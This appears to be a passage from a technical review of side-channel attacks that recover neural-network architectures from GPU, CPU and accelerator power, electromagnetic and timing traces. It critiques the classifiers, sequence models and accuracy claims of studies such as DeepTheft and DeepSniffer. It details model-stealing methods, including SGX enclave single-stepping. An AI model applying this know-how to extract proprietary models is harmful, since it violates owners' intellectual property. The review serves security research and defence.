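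Most convolutional classifiers pool in small groups and then flatten the results into one long list for a fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight for each position, so the classifier remains sensitive to large shifts. This sensitivity can help, because the position of the last activity in a trace indicates the running time, which pooling over the whole trace would discard.

Flattening can also undo the reduction in weights. A hundred filters of width 9 produce 999,200 outputs from a trace of 10,000 samples. Connecting all of these to 100 hidden units would take almost 100 million weights, a hundred times as many as the fully connected classifier's first layer. Pooling or a larger stride reduces the number of outputs.

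Most evidence on how well convolutional networks cope with shifts in the traces comes from attacks on ciphers. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Timon in which a convolutional network recovered keys from misaligned traces on which classical correlation analysis had failed. Explicit alignment can still do better, as DTW did in Golder and colleagues' experiment.

Transformers, another option, calculate how relevant each part of a trace is to every other part, so they can combine distant events without very wide filters. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes one, TransNet, that tolerates misaligned traces without manual preprocessing, but its targets are also ciphers.

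### Fifteen image networks on a Jetson Nano

Horváth and colleagues used a one-dimensional convolutional network to identify architectures from the electromagnetic emission of a Jetson Nano's GPU. Their 15 candidates were seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNetMobile, with 2.5 to 43.3 million parameters each. They scanned the chip with a probe, without opening its package, and found several positions where the signal was strong enough. All the candidates ran in NVIDIA's TensorRT software at half precision and processed one 32 × 32 colour image at a time.

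This is the design of the classifier:

| Layer | Settings |
|---|---|
| Convolution | 32 filters of width 500, stride 50, ReLU |
| Convolution | 32 filters of width 300, stride 10, ReLU |
| Max-pooling | Groups of 10, stride 5 |
| Fully connected | 32 units, ReLU |
| Dropout | 20% |
| Fully connected | 15 units, softmax |

Dropout sets a random 20% of the values to zero at each training step, which discourages the classifier from relying on any single value. The filters are much wider than those in image networks. If the convolutions use no padding, each pooled value summarises 19,950 consecutive input values, and the range for the next pooled value starts 2,500 input values later. A delay of a few hundred input values should therefore have little effect, while a delay of 2,500 moves every pooled value to the next position.

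For a trace of 100,000 values, this classifier would have about 358,000 weights, most of them in the second convolution. A fully connected layer with 32 units would need 3.2 million weights for the same input. Horváth and colleagues do not state the length of their inputs or whether the classifier received the raw traces or the one-microsecond averages that they inspected by eye. The first filters therefore cover either half a microsecond or half a millisecond, so it is hard to tell whether they respond to individual operations or to whole layers.

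For each architecture, the researchers recorded 200 traces from each of five models for training and validation, and 20 from each of three test models. This gave 10,500 training traces, 4,500 validation traces and 900 test traces. The researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting. Test accuracy was 99%, compared with 6.7% for chance, but they used the same board for profiling and for the attack.

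An accuracy of 99% means about nine errors, but Horváth and colleagues do not publish a confusion matrix or say which architectures the classifier confused. Each architecture had 60 test traces, so if all nine errors were on traces from one architecture, the classifier would have identified that architecture only 85% of the time.

Their visual comparison suggests where errors are likely. MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3-small have very similar running times and related building blocks, and the EfficientNets also produce patterns like those of the MobileNets. NASNetMobile takes about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often drops almost to zero, so this pair should be easier to separate.

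### Layer settings on NVIDIA's accelerator

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) attacked the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open-source circuit that runs neural networks and is included in NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier boards. They installed its smallest version on an FPGA and measured power consumption while Linux ran alongside it. They trained eight convolutional classifiers to identify separate properties of a layer, rather than to choose from a list of whole networks. Each classifier receives the trace of one layer and gives a single answer for the whole trace, unlike the recurrent networks that label each time step.

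The classifiers were trained on traces from about 42 small networks, each with one convolution layer, one pooling layer and one fully connected layer. Power was sampled two billion times per second, and more than two million samples were reduced to at most 30,000. Averaging had blurred important peaks, so the reduction divided the trace into overlapping windows and kept the maximum of one window, the minimum of the next, and so on.

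They also folded each trace into a grid, typically of 200 × 100 values, and used the 3 × 3 filters common in image networks. If each row holds 100 values, a filter combines three neighbouring values with the three values 100 positions earlier and the three 100 positions later. This can help if the signal repeats about every 100 values, but otherwise values in adjacent rows have no special relationship.

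Even with folding, the classifier for kernel size has about 10.26 million weights, more than 99% of them in the fully connected layer after flattening. A fully connected layer with the same number of units would need only 2.56 million weights if it received the 20,000 values directly. The classifier still learned the task from 3,000 traces in 12 epochs, which suggests that the task was easy.

The table lists results for Gupta and colleagues' own networks and for LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Padding is the number of rows and columns of empty pixels that a layer adds to each edge of the image.

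| Property | Possible answers | Training traces | Accuracy on own networks | Accuracy on LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution kernel size | 3 | 3,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Convolution padding | 5 | 4,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Convolution stride | 5 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 98% |
| Kernels running in parallel | 4 | 6,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel size and parallel kernels together | 12 | 6,000 | 99.9% | 97% |
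| Average or max-pooling | 2 | 10,000 | 96.7% | 95% |
| Pooling kernel size | 2 | 9,000 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Pooling stride | 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 99% |

An attacker can use the number of parallel kernels to work out the number of output neurons. This version of NVDLA computes up to eight outputs at once, so a fully connected layer with 500 outputs produces 62 long peaks and a shorter one for the last four outputs (62 × 8 + 4 = 500). The attacker counts the full batches of eight and determines the size of the last one from the height of the signal. The same procedure gives the number of kernels in a convolution layer.

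None of the eight classifiers predicts the number of layers. Gupta and colleagues instead count the layers in a slower recording of the whole run, where LeNet produces three clear peaks. They suggest that a trained classifier could find such peaks automatically. Standard versions of LeNet have at least four convolution and fully connected layers in total, so counting these peaks would miss at least one layer. The researchers warn that the count may require careful inspection because a layer's computation can last only a few microseconds.

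The LeNet results are weaker evidence than they seem. All 100 test traces come from LeNet's first convolution and pooling layers, so every trace has the same correct answer for a given property. A classifier that always gave that answer would score 100%. The usual LeNet for Caffe, the software that NVDLA supports, also begins with 20 kernels of size 5 × 5 and 2 × 2 max-pooling, the same settings as one of the training networks. If Gupta and colleagues used this LeNet, the test did not include any new layer settings.

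Another problem with the result for pooling kernel size is that the two networks used for it also differ in the number of convolution kernels, with four in one and one in the other. The pooling layer therefore processes four times as much data in the first network, and the classifier may have learned to recognise this difference. The networks used for the other pooling properties and for convolution kernel size, padding and stride differ only in the property being tested.

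### Transformers as victims

*Energon* applies a convolutional classifier to GPU power and temperature. The researchers recorded each transformer for 120 seconds at seven readings per second, or about 840 readings per signal. The classifier has three convolution layers with 32, 16 and 8 filters, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. The researchers collected 100 traces per model and used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

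At this sampling rate, a small convolutional network on a laptop GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible sign of its layers. The power draw of a translation transformer rose in steps, because each new word gave it a longer text to process. The researchers therefore concentrated on transformers. They tested the classifier on nine that they had built themselves, and it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate words to one another. It made errors only when choosing between four depths for models with 16 heads, where its accuracy was 96.25%.

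Published models were harder to identify. Averaged over five train-test splits, accuracy in identifying a model's family was 89% for eight language models and 84.75% for eight vision models, so the study's headline figure of more than 89% does not apply to vision. The best splits reached 95% for language and 91.25% for vision. Each group had four families, but they were not equally common. Always answering "T5" would be right for 50% of the language traces, and always answering "Meta" would be right for 37.5% of the vision traces. The classifiers achieved almost the same share of the possible improvement over these guesses in both groups, 78% for language and 76% for vision.

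### Testing whether a deep classifier is necessary

None of these three studies reports how a simple classifier performs on the same traces, so their accuracies show that the traces are separable but not that an attacker needs a deep network to separate them. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their architectures are not difficult to distinguish and call their almost perfect accuracy unsurprising.

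A decision tree with two features, the running time and the share of readings close to zero, would be a good baseline for the Jetson Nano. The running time should separate most networks within a family, and the share of readings close to zero should separate NASNetMobile from EfficientNetB4. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier attack that identified ResNets and VGGs on an Intel accelerator from running time alone. For *Energon*, average power and final temperature would be obvious features, since both increase with model size. PCA with nearest neighbours would be a suitable baseline for any of the three, since it worked well for Lomet and colleagues on their FPGA accelerator.

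If running time is enough to identify a network, adding electromagnetic noise will not protect it, and the defender needs to make different networks take the same time to run.

On NVDLA, a simple rule might well identify kernel size as accurately as the classifier does, because a larger kernel makes the individual peaks wider, while padding changes the number of peaks but not their width. The strongest evidence for using a trained classifier is that it distinguished average from max-pooling with 96.7% accuracy, even though the two operations take the same time and Gupta and colleagues could not see any difference between their traces. Logistic regression on the same values might also have found the difference.

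Comparisons on related tasks give mixed results. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tries to infer the topic of a conversation with a language model from the size and timing of encrypted network packets. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, gave consistently strong results with less computation than an LSTM or the transformer BERT. The choice between two deep classifiers can still matter a great deal for a particular target. For one of the 28 language models tested, BERT scored 97.6% and the LSTM 70.0% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

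## Recurrent networks that recover the sequence of layers

To reconstruct a network that is not on a list of candidates, the attacker needs a sequence of predictions that follows its layers in order, instead of one prediction per trace. Most such attacks use a recurrent network, which reads a trace one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next.

### How an LSTM remembers earlier steps

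The usual choice is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). At time step *t*, it receives the new measurements *x*ₜ and its own previous output *h*ₜ₋₁. It also keeps a memory, a list of numbers *c*ₜ called the cell state. Three gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what the LSTM erases from this memory, what it adds and what it passes on:

| Part | Equation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | *f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*x*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁) | Share of each old memory value to keep |
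| Input gate | *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*x*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂) | Share of each new value to add |
| Candidate values | *g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*x*ₜ + *U*₃*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₃) | New values, between −1 and 1 |
| Cell state | *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ | Updated memory |
| Output gate | *o*ₜ = σ(*W*₄*x*ₜ + *U*₄*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₄) | Share of the memory to pass on |
| Output | *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ × tanh(*c*ₜ) | Input to the next step and to the layer that chooses a label |

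The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) keeps the gates between 0 and 1, and × multiplies the lists entry by entry. Training sets the weights *W* and *U* and the constants *b*, and the network uses the same values at every step.

Suppose one memory value records that a convolution has just run. During the convolution, the input gate and the candidate value are both near 1, which sets the memory value to about 1. The input gate then closes, and the forget gate determines how long the record lasts. With a forget gate of 0.9, the value falls to 0.35 after ten steps. With 0.99, it takes about 100 steps to fall that far, and after 500 steps less than 1% remains. The influence of distant steps on training fades in a similar way, so LSTMs have difficulty with very long traces. For this reason, Park and colleagues cut their traces into segments of 500 instructions.

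### Why the neighbouring layers help

A recurrent network's memory is useful because designers tend to arrange layers in the same few orders. Hu, Liang and colleagues observed in *DeepSniffer* (2020) that a typical block starts with a convolution or fully connected layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales the results, may come next, followed by an activation such as ReLU and sometimes pooling. A fully connected layer seldom comes directly after a convolution, because two linear operations in a row achieve no more than one.

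These habits can settle an ambiguous case. Suppose a segment of a trace fits ReLU and pooling equally well, but in the training networks ReLU follows a convolution nine times as often as pooling does. If the previous layer was a convolution, the probability of ReLU rises from 50% to 90%. In the Darknet library, dropout layers and cost layers execute identical instructions during inference, so Park and colleagues could tell them apart only by the layers before and after them.

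An attacker analyses the trace after the run has finished, so a classifier can use later layers as well as earlier ones to identify each layer. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) does this by combining one LSTM that reads the trace forwards with another that reads it backwards.

Relying on context can also cause errors. The network that Hu and colleagues recovered from ResNet-18 has an extra ReLU after the last batch normalisation. ReLU follows batch normalisation in many other places, which may have contributed to the mistake.

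### From time steps to layers

An LSTM produces an output at every time step, so an attacker can use it to label each step with the layer that was running, then merge neighbouring steps with the same label to recover the sequence of layers. If the attacker uses only the last output, the LSTM gives the whole trace a single label, like the classifiers in the earlier sections.

Training such a model requires a correct label for every time step. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, took these labels from the deep-learning library's profiler. The profiler and the magnetic sensor ran on different clocks, so the researchers started each recording with a short burst of intense GPU work and used the resulting spike to line up the two records.

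Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from speech recognition, needs only the correct order of the layers, not their start and end times. It adds a blank to the list of labels. To get the sequence of layers, CTC merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. For example, "conv conv blank relu relu blank conv" becomes "conv blank relu blank conv" after merging and "conv relu conv" after the blanks are deleted. A blank between two identical labels keeps them from merging, so "conv blank conv" gives two convolutions.

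CTC training maximises the total probability of all the labellings that collapse to the correct sequence. With three time steps and the correct sequence "conv, relu", there are five: "conv conv relu", "conv relu relu", "blank conv relu", "conv blank relu" and "conv relu blank". Suppose the LSTM gives these probabilities:

| Time step | Conv | ReLU | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
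| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The first labelling has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 14.4%. The other four have probabilities of 14.4%, 4.8%, 7.2% and 4.8%, so the total is 45.6% and the loss is −ln 0.456 = 0.79. For longer traces, the attacker can compute the total without listing every labelling by using a table similar to the one for dynamic time warping. To decode a new trace, the attacker can use beam search, which extends the most probable partial sequences one step at a time and drops the rest.

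### Counting the errors in a sequence

The layer error rate is the edit distance between the predicted and true sequences, divided by the length of the true sequence. The edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the prediction. If the model predicts "conv, relu, conv" and the truth is "conv, relu, conv, relu, pool", two layers are missing and the layer error rate is 2/5, or 0.4.

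Studies define such rates slightly differently. *DeepTheft* reports an accuracy, defined as one minus a normalised edit distance. Park and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the longer sequence. If a model adds two layers to a true sequence of three, the layer error rate is 2/3 but Park and colleagues' rate is 2/5.

Small error rates compound over a long sequence, and the classifier has to label more operations than the number in a network's name suggests. ResNet-50 performs 174 operations, counting every batch normalisation, ReLU, addition and pooling step. If the classifier were 99% accurate on each operation and its errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right about 17% of the time, compared with about 60% for a sequence of 50 labels.

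### Four signals and their results

The main studies of layer-sequence recovery used very different signals:

| Study | Side channel | Sequence model | Test networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPU timing and memory traffic | LSTM with CTC | Published image networks | Layer error rate of 0.017 to 0.144 |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field of a GPU's power cable | BiLSTM, one label per reading | 64 networks | Mean normalised edit distance of 0.118 |
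| *DeepTheft* | Energy used by a CPU and its memory | Convolutional network with BiLSTM, one label per reading | 1,152 networks | Mean normalised edit distance of 0.0025 |
| Park and colleagues | Duration of single CPU instructions | Convolutional network with BiLSTM, one label per instruction | 100 random networks in each of three libraries | 93.6% to 97.3% of layer types and hyperparameters |

The results do not rank the models, because each study tested different networks on different hardware.

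Hu and colleagues gave their LSTM the duration of each function that the GPU ran, the amounts of data the function read and wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. CTC suits this input because one layer may call several GPU functions, and the software library can choose different functions for the same type of layer.

The researchers considered two attackers. One picks up timing and data volumes from electromagnetic emissions. The other taps the memory bus and also sees the addresses, which show how far back in the sequence a function's inputs were produced. The researchers emulated both kinds of recording with the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40 GPU instead of building the taps, so their results assume that an attacker could obtain equally clean data. When they added random noise to the measurements, the average error rate rose from 0.08 at 5% noise to 0.16 at 30%.

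For training and validation, they generated 8,500 random networks. The LSTM then had to recover published ones:

| Network | Assumed access | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Electromagnetic | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | Electromagnetic | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Memory bus | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Memory bus | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Memory bus | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | Memory bus | 0.144 |

ResNet-152 performs 514 operations by the same count as above, so an error rate of 0.068 would mean about 35 corrections. The recovered sequence would be good enough to recognise the general design but far from an exact copy.

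Hu and colleagues also measured how much context contributed by training a multilayer perceptron to label each GPU function without its neighbours. Its error rate was 0.18 on simple chains of layers and 0.5 on networks with more complex connections, while the LSTM's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. The growing gap suggests that neighbours matter more in complex networks, although the two models differed in type as well as in their access to context.

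Another attack from 2020, *Leaky DNN* by Wei and colleagues, exploited context switches, in which a GPU changes from one program to another. According to *DeepTheft*, the attack slowed the victim's transitions between layer operations to collect more samples of each operation, which improved its predictions of a shallow network's architecture. *DeepTheft* gives no score for the attack.

### Correct readings and incorrect sequences

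Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field 47,000 times per second. Their two-layer BiLSTM read 128 samples (about 2.7 milliseconds) at a time. They trained it on 500 networks, including random designs and variants of VGG and ResNet, and tested it on 64 others.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the BiLSTM labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly. But convolutions take so long that they account for 75% of the test readings, so always answering "convolution" would score 75%. F1 was 0.99 for convolutions, 0.81 for max-pooling and 0.50 for average pooling. For activation functions, it ranged from 0.59 for sigmoid and ELU to 0.91 for ReLU. The macro-F1, which is the average over all twelve types, was only 0.79.

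Rare, short steps matter as much as long ones in a layer sequence. Maia and colleagues therefore corrected the BiLSTM's output with a few rules that merged neighbouring steps of the same type, removed pooling steps that came before an activation, and deleted activations that lasted longer than the preceding convolution. The rules repair many errors, but they would give the wrong sequence for a network that pools before its activation.

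After these corrections, 40 of the 64 sequences matched exactly, so the mean edit distance of 0.118 comes entirely from the other 24, which averaged about 0.31. If errors had occurred independently at a rate of 0.118 per step, even a ten-step network would have been fully correct only 28% of the time. Errors evidently clustered in certain networks. An attacker would benefit from knowing which reconstructions contain errors, but the average doesn't identify them.

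*DeepTheft* used far fewer readings. Its attacker runs in a software container, an isolated environment that shares a computer with the victim's container, and reads the processor's built-in energy meters 1,000 times per second. At this rate, the attacker would miss many layers if the victim processed one image at a time, so the researchers submitted batches of 64 to 256 images. The segments they later analysed for layer settings lasted about a second on average, but some linear (fully connected) layers lasted only one or two readings. Maia and colleagues also needed large batches to get a clear signal, and suggest restricting the victim to one image at a time as a defence.

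The sequence model in *DeepTheft* combines a BiLSTM with a U-Net, a convolutional network designed to divide images into regions. The first half of the U-Net shortens the trace by a factor of 16, and the BiLSTM processes the shortened trace. The second half restores the original length and labels every reading. Direct connections from the first half to the second preserve details that the shortening would lose.

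Ordinary cross-entropy gives every reading the same weight, so a convolution with 1,000 readings counts 500 times as much as a linear layer with two. *DeepTheft* adds a second loss that weights all layers equally. The additional loss for a trace is −Σₘ ln *p*ₘ, where *p*ₘ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct type, averaged over the readings of layer *m*. Like CTC, this loss is computed over the whole sequence. It takes less computation than CTC because the start and end of each training layer are known, so there is only one correct labelling.

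The researchers measured what each part contributed by training on 500 networks:

| Model | Readings labelled correctly | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM alone | 89.88% | 54.45% |
| U-Net alone | 96.57% | 58.16% |
| Full model without BiLSTM | 98.32% | 78.19% |
| Full model without the additional loss | 98.03% | 83.58% |
| Full model | 99.01% | 96.23% |

Without the additional loss, the model still labelled 98% of the readings correctly, but its sequence accuracy fell by more than 12 percentage points. A single mislabelled reading can split a layer in two. If a convolution has 100 readings and the model labels one in the middle as ReLU, 99% of the readings are right, but merging them gives "conv, relu, conv" instead of "conv", which takes two corrections to fix.

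The BiLSTM in the first row reproduces the model of Maia and colleagues, and its low score may partly reflect settings chosen for other traces. In their test data, an average step has about 105 readings, so a window of 128 often includes a neighbouring step. In *DeepTheft*, the average segment has 1,024 readings. If *DeepTheft* kept the original window, most windows would have fallen inside a single layer and contained no context from neighbouring layers. The BiLSTM also took about 13 minutes for each pass through the training traces, compared with half a minute for the full model.

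The full model in *DeepTheft*, trained on all 10,000 training networks, reached 99.75% sequence accuracy and recovered almost all the test sequences exactly. It reached 99.04% when retrained on clock-frequency traces. This is strong evidence that the method does not depend on one signal, although both tests used the same processor and the same networks.

### Connections and sizes

A list of layers is not yet a complete architecture. The attacker still needs the connections between the layers and their sizes.

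Hu and colleagues infer the connections between layers from memory addresses. During inference, the weights and the input image do not change, so data that the GPU writes and later reads back must be the output of a layer. If layer 9 reads an address that layer 4 wrote, the attacker concludes that layer 4 feeds layer 9. The attacker needs only a few such addresses, not a complete record of memory traffic.

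Without addresses, the order of operations can be misleading. Maia and colleagues assume that networks follow a mostly linear order, and they tested a defence that exploits this assumption by adding operations whose results the network never uses. The BiLSTM labelled these operations correctly, but they still made the reconstruction wrong because the magnetic signal didn't show that their results were unused. The defence also slowed the network down.

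Hu and colleagues estimate layer sizes from the amount of data that each ReLU reads from memory. In ResNet-18, the output of the first convolution has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 values, and their estimate was 803,008. However, the number of values does not determine the shape. A layer output with 64 channels of 56 × 56 values is the same size as one with 256 channels of 28 × 28, so the researchers chose at random among the shapes that satisfied their constraints.

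These imprecise copies were still useful for attacks. In tests on ResNet-18, adversarial examples built on four copies with different random sizes succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for examples built on other ResNets. The correct sequence and connections seem to matter more for these attacks than exact sizes.

Maia and colleagues estimate each size with a separate neural network, so the estimates for neighbouring layers may conflict. They resolve these conflicts with integer programming, which finds the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. If *x*ᵢ* is the first estimate of hyperparameter *i* and *x*ᵢ is its final value, the program minimises Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*)². For example, if the estimates are 62 for the output channels of one layer and 66 for the input channels of the next, the program sets both to 64 because they must be equal, which gives a sum of 2² + 2²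 = 8.

Other constraints tie a convolution's output size to its input size, kernel size and padding, and require kernel sizes to be odd. The resulting network is always valid but can still differ from the original. For example, if both estimates are too low by the same amount, they agree and the program does not correct them. After training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the reconstructed AlexNet had an accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 81.7% for the original. Reconstructions from the other three GPUs gave similar results, so they probably differed from the original in some detail.

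*DeepTheft* calculates the number of kernels in a convolution from a model's estimate of the layer's total multiplications. This total is the product of the number of kernels, the input channels, the kernel height and width, the output height and width, and the batch size. The attacker already knows or has estimated the other factors, so dividing the total by them gives the number of kernels. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 3 × 3 kernels, a 56 × 56 output and a batch of 128 images performs about 231 million multiplications per kernel, so an estimated total of 27.3 billion would imply 118 kernels.

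The final step rounds this number to a power of two, here 128. The indirect method had an F1 of 98.9% on the number of kernels, compared with 93.3% for a model that predicted the number directly. With only 2,500 training traces, the scores were 97.1% and 72.5%. The rounding corrects small errors for common designs, but it would give 256 for a layer with 192 kernels.

### Single-stepping a secure enclave

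Park and colleagues attacked networks inside Intel SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The operating system still decides when the program runs, so an attacker with full control of it can use a tool called SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave after roughly every instruction and measure how long each one took. The attacker also needs a copy of the program that runs in the enclave, including the exact version of its deep-learning library. A dishonest cloud provider could meet these conditions.

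A single duration reveals little because many instructions take similar amounts of time, so the classifier, a CNN-BiLSTM, also uses the surrounding durations. Three convolutional layers find patterns in the durations, two recurrent (BiLSTM) layers relate these patterns to those before and after them, and a fully connected layer assigns each instruction to a library function. Merging consecutive repeated labels gives the sequence of functions. The attacker splits this sequence at a function that marks the start of each layer, then compares each piece with the function sequences of known layer types. If none matches exactly, the attacker chooses the one with the smallest edit distance.

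The attacker obtains most of the sizes by counting how many times loops repeat. A hidden semi-Markov model finds the most probable series of code blocks, treating each short block as a hidden state that lasts for a known number of instructions. In a loop that adds a constant to every output of a layer, if the loop's body runs three times, the layer has three outputs.

The researchers averaged fifty recordings of each victim to reduce noise. On average, they recovered 97.3% of the components (layer types and hyperparameters) in Darknet, 96.4% in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% in ONNX Runtime. In the worst reconstructions, they recovered 75%, 68.2% and 65.5%, respectively. They identified the correct number of layers for every victim, but the correct window size and stride of max-pooling layers in only 71% of cases in Darknet and 58% in TensorFlow Lite.

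The classifier's scores for functions were almost perfect, but Park and colleagues had first merged functions that it often confused and retrained it. The scores for layers and hyperparameters are better evidence, since an attacker needs the architecture, not the function names. Each new library requires manual analysis, and each new version requires repeating some of it.

### New combinations and new layer types

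Sequence models can recover networks that were absent from training, as long as those networks consist of familiar layers. The clearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained only on random networks and still recovered VGG and ResNet sequences with few errors. This test was easier than it sounds because the random networks contained the main ingredients of a ResNet, namely convolutions followed by ReLU, optional batch normalisation, and shortcut connections. The error rate was highest for NASNet, which has deeper and more complex connections.

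Park and colleagues built their random training networks from 24 combinations of layers, then tested the attack on two published networks, LeNet and VGG-7, that fit none of those combinations. The attack identified every layer type in both. It got hyperparameters wrong in two LeNet layers and the activation function wrong in one VGG-7 layer. Two small networks are not much evidence that the attack works on unfamiliar architectures, but the errors are minor.

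The 99.75% in *DeepTheft* comes from a weaker test of new combinations. None of the 1,152 test networks appeared in training, but the researchers generated the test and training networks by the same rules and split them at random. The test set contained 536 ResNet variants, and the training set contained another 4,648. Many test networks may therefore have closely resembled networks in the training set.

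No such result supports the recovery of new layer types. A sequence model has one output for each layer type it was trained on, so it has no correct label for any other operation. Hu and colleagues used seven types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation. Transformers also use layer normalisation and softmax, which are not on this list. The model might label a softmax as ReLU, or it might label it as blank, in which case CTC decoding would leave it out of the sequence.

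Familiar layers can cause the same problem when the software runs them in an unfamiliar way, for example after a compiler merges several operations into one. For this reason, Maia and colleagues suggest using non-standard software as a defence. *DeepTheft* also excludes grouped convolutions, which process subsets of the channels separately and are common in lightweight networks such as MobileNets. Attackers can add such operations to the training data and retrain the model, as Hu and colleagues propose, but they first have to suspect that the victim uses them.

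## Studies that compare classifiers on the same traces

An SVM identified six networks on a Raspberry Pi with 96.5% accuracy, and MiniRocket identified twelve on another Raspberry Pi with 97.5% to 99.7%. The two studies used different networks and signals, so comparing these figures does not show which classifier is better. A study can isolate the effect of the classifier only if it trains and tests several classifiers on the same traces. Few studies of neural networks do this, and most of those compare only two or three classifiers.

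### Ten networks on a desktop graphics card

Arefin and Serwadda considered a customer who buys software containing a protected network and runs it on their own computer to copy the network's design. They ran ten image networks on a Windows desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 2060 GPU and read six power sensors with the monitoring program GPU-Z. The networks were AlexNet, DenseNet-121, DPN-131, InceptionV4, NASNet-Large, PolyNet, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet, VGG-11 and Xception. Each has a different design, so the classifiers did not have to distinguish members of the same family.

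Each network processed two sets of 100 images. One set contained 50 cats and 50 dogs, and the other contained random images from ImageNet. The tsfresh library converted the power readings for each image into summary features, such as the variance, the entropy and the position of the last minimum. Arefin and Serwadda used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing:

| Images | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gap |
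|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 62.96% | 73.57% | 10.6 points |
| Random images | 69.43% | 82.81% | 13.4 points |

Chance accuracy is 10%, so the power readings contain information that separates the ten recordings. The random forest did better on both image sets, but some of its lead may come from how the researchers prepared the data. One feature, the absolute energy of the GPU chip's power, has values in the thousands, while others are much smaller. Such differences in scale can hurt logistic regression but not a random forest, and the study mentions neither rescaling nor tuning.

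### How precise the 13-point gap is

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of examples. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* independent examples, the interval extends on either side of the measured gap by

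1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

If each image gave one example, the test set for the random images had 300 examples (10 networks × 100 images × 30%). The formula then gives a margin of ±6.7 points, so the interval runs from 6.7 to 20.1 points. For the cat and dog images, it runs from 3.2 to 18.0 points, so neither interval includes zero.

The figure of 300 is an estimate, because Arefin and Serwadda do not state the size of the test set. None of their four accuracies is an exact multiple of 1/300, but their results for individual networks in a later test include 23.8% (5 out of 21) and 41.9% (13 out of 31). These fractions suggest 20 to 30 test examples per network, so 300 is probably about right.

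The formula also assumes that each classifier had its own test set, although both classified the same examples. An example that is hard for one classifier is often hard for the other, and a paired analysis accounts for this by counting only the examples on which they disagree. On 300 examples, the forest would have classified about 40 more correctly than logistic regression. If there were 60 that only the forest got right and 20 that only logistic regression got right, the interval would extend 5.6 points either way instead of 6.7. Publishing the individual predictions, or just these two counts, would let readers calculate the narrower interval.

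Dependence between examples from the same recording has the opposite effect. If a recording contributes *m* test examples whose results have an average correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 30 examples per network and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 3.9, which makes the interval about twice as wide. It then extends 13.3 points either side of the 13.4-point gap and barely excludes zero. Adding more images to the same ten recordings would not solve this, because the new examples would share the same recording conditions.

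### One recording session per network

Arefin and Serwadda restarted GPU-Z and cleared its log after testing each network, so all of a network's examples came from its own session. Conditions can change between sessions, for example, if the GPU warms up, its fan changes speed, or Windows starts a background task. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the session instead of the architecture. A confidence interval does not account for this confounding.

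Suppose the GPU is cool while running AlexNet and warmer while running VGG-11, and the extra heat adds half a watt to every VGG-11 reading. A random split would put cool AlexNet examples and warm VGG-11 examples in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could use the half watt to tell the networks apart. An attacker who recorded VGG-11 on a cool GPU the next day would then get the wrong answer. The readings that Arefin and Serwadda plot from one sensor span only about 2.5 watts across all ten networks, so even a small change in conditions could matter.

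Confounding could also exaggerate the difference between the classifiers. A random forest can easily put thresholds around a narrow band of power levels that occurred in only one session. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has more trouble with narrow bands, as its 41.6% accuracy on three features in *EZClone* suggests. Part of the forest's lead might therefore come from being better at telling sessions apart.

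Arefin and Serwadda could have checked this by training the classifiers on the cat and dog images and testing them on the random images, which would have required recognising each network in a different recording. Instead, they report results for each image set separately. They attribute the higher accuracy on random images to the greater variety of those images, and recommend that attackers use varied inputs. But the two sets also came from different recordings, so the same confounding affects that conclusion.

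### Thirty-two variants

The study's other two tests have only one reported accuracy each, so they do not compare classifiers, but they help to interpret the first test. In one, Arefin and Serwadda trained on seven of the ten networks and assigned 32 variants to these seven families. They report an accuracy of up to 41% in the introduction and 42% in the results section. Random guessing would score 14%, and always answering "VGG" would score 25% because eight of the variants are VGGs.

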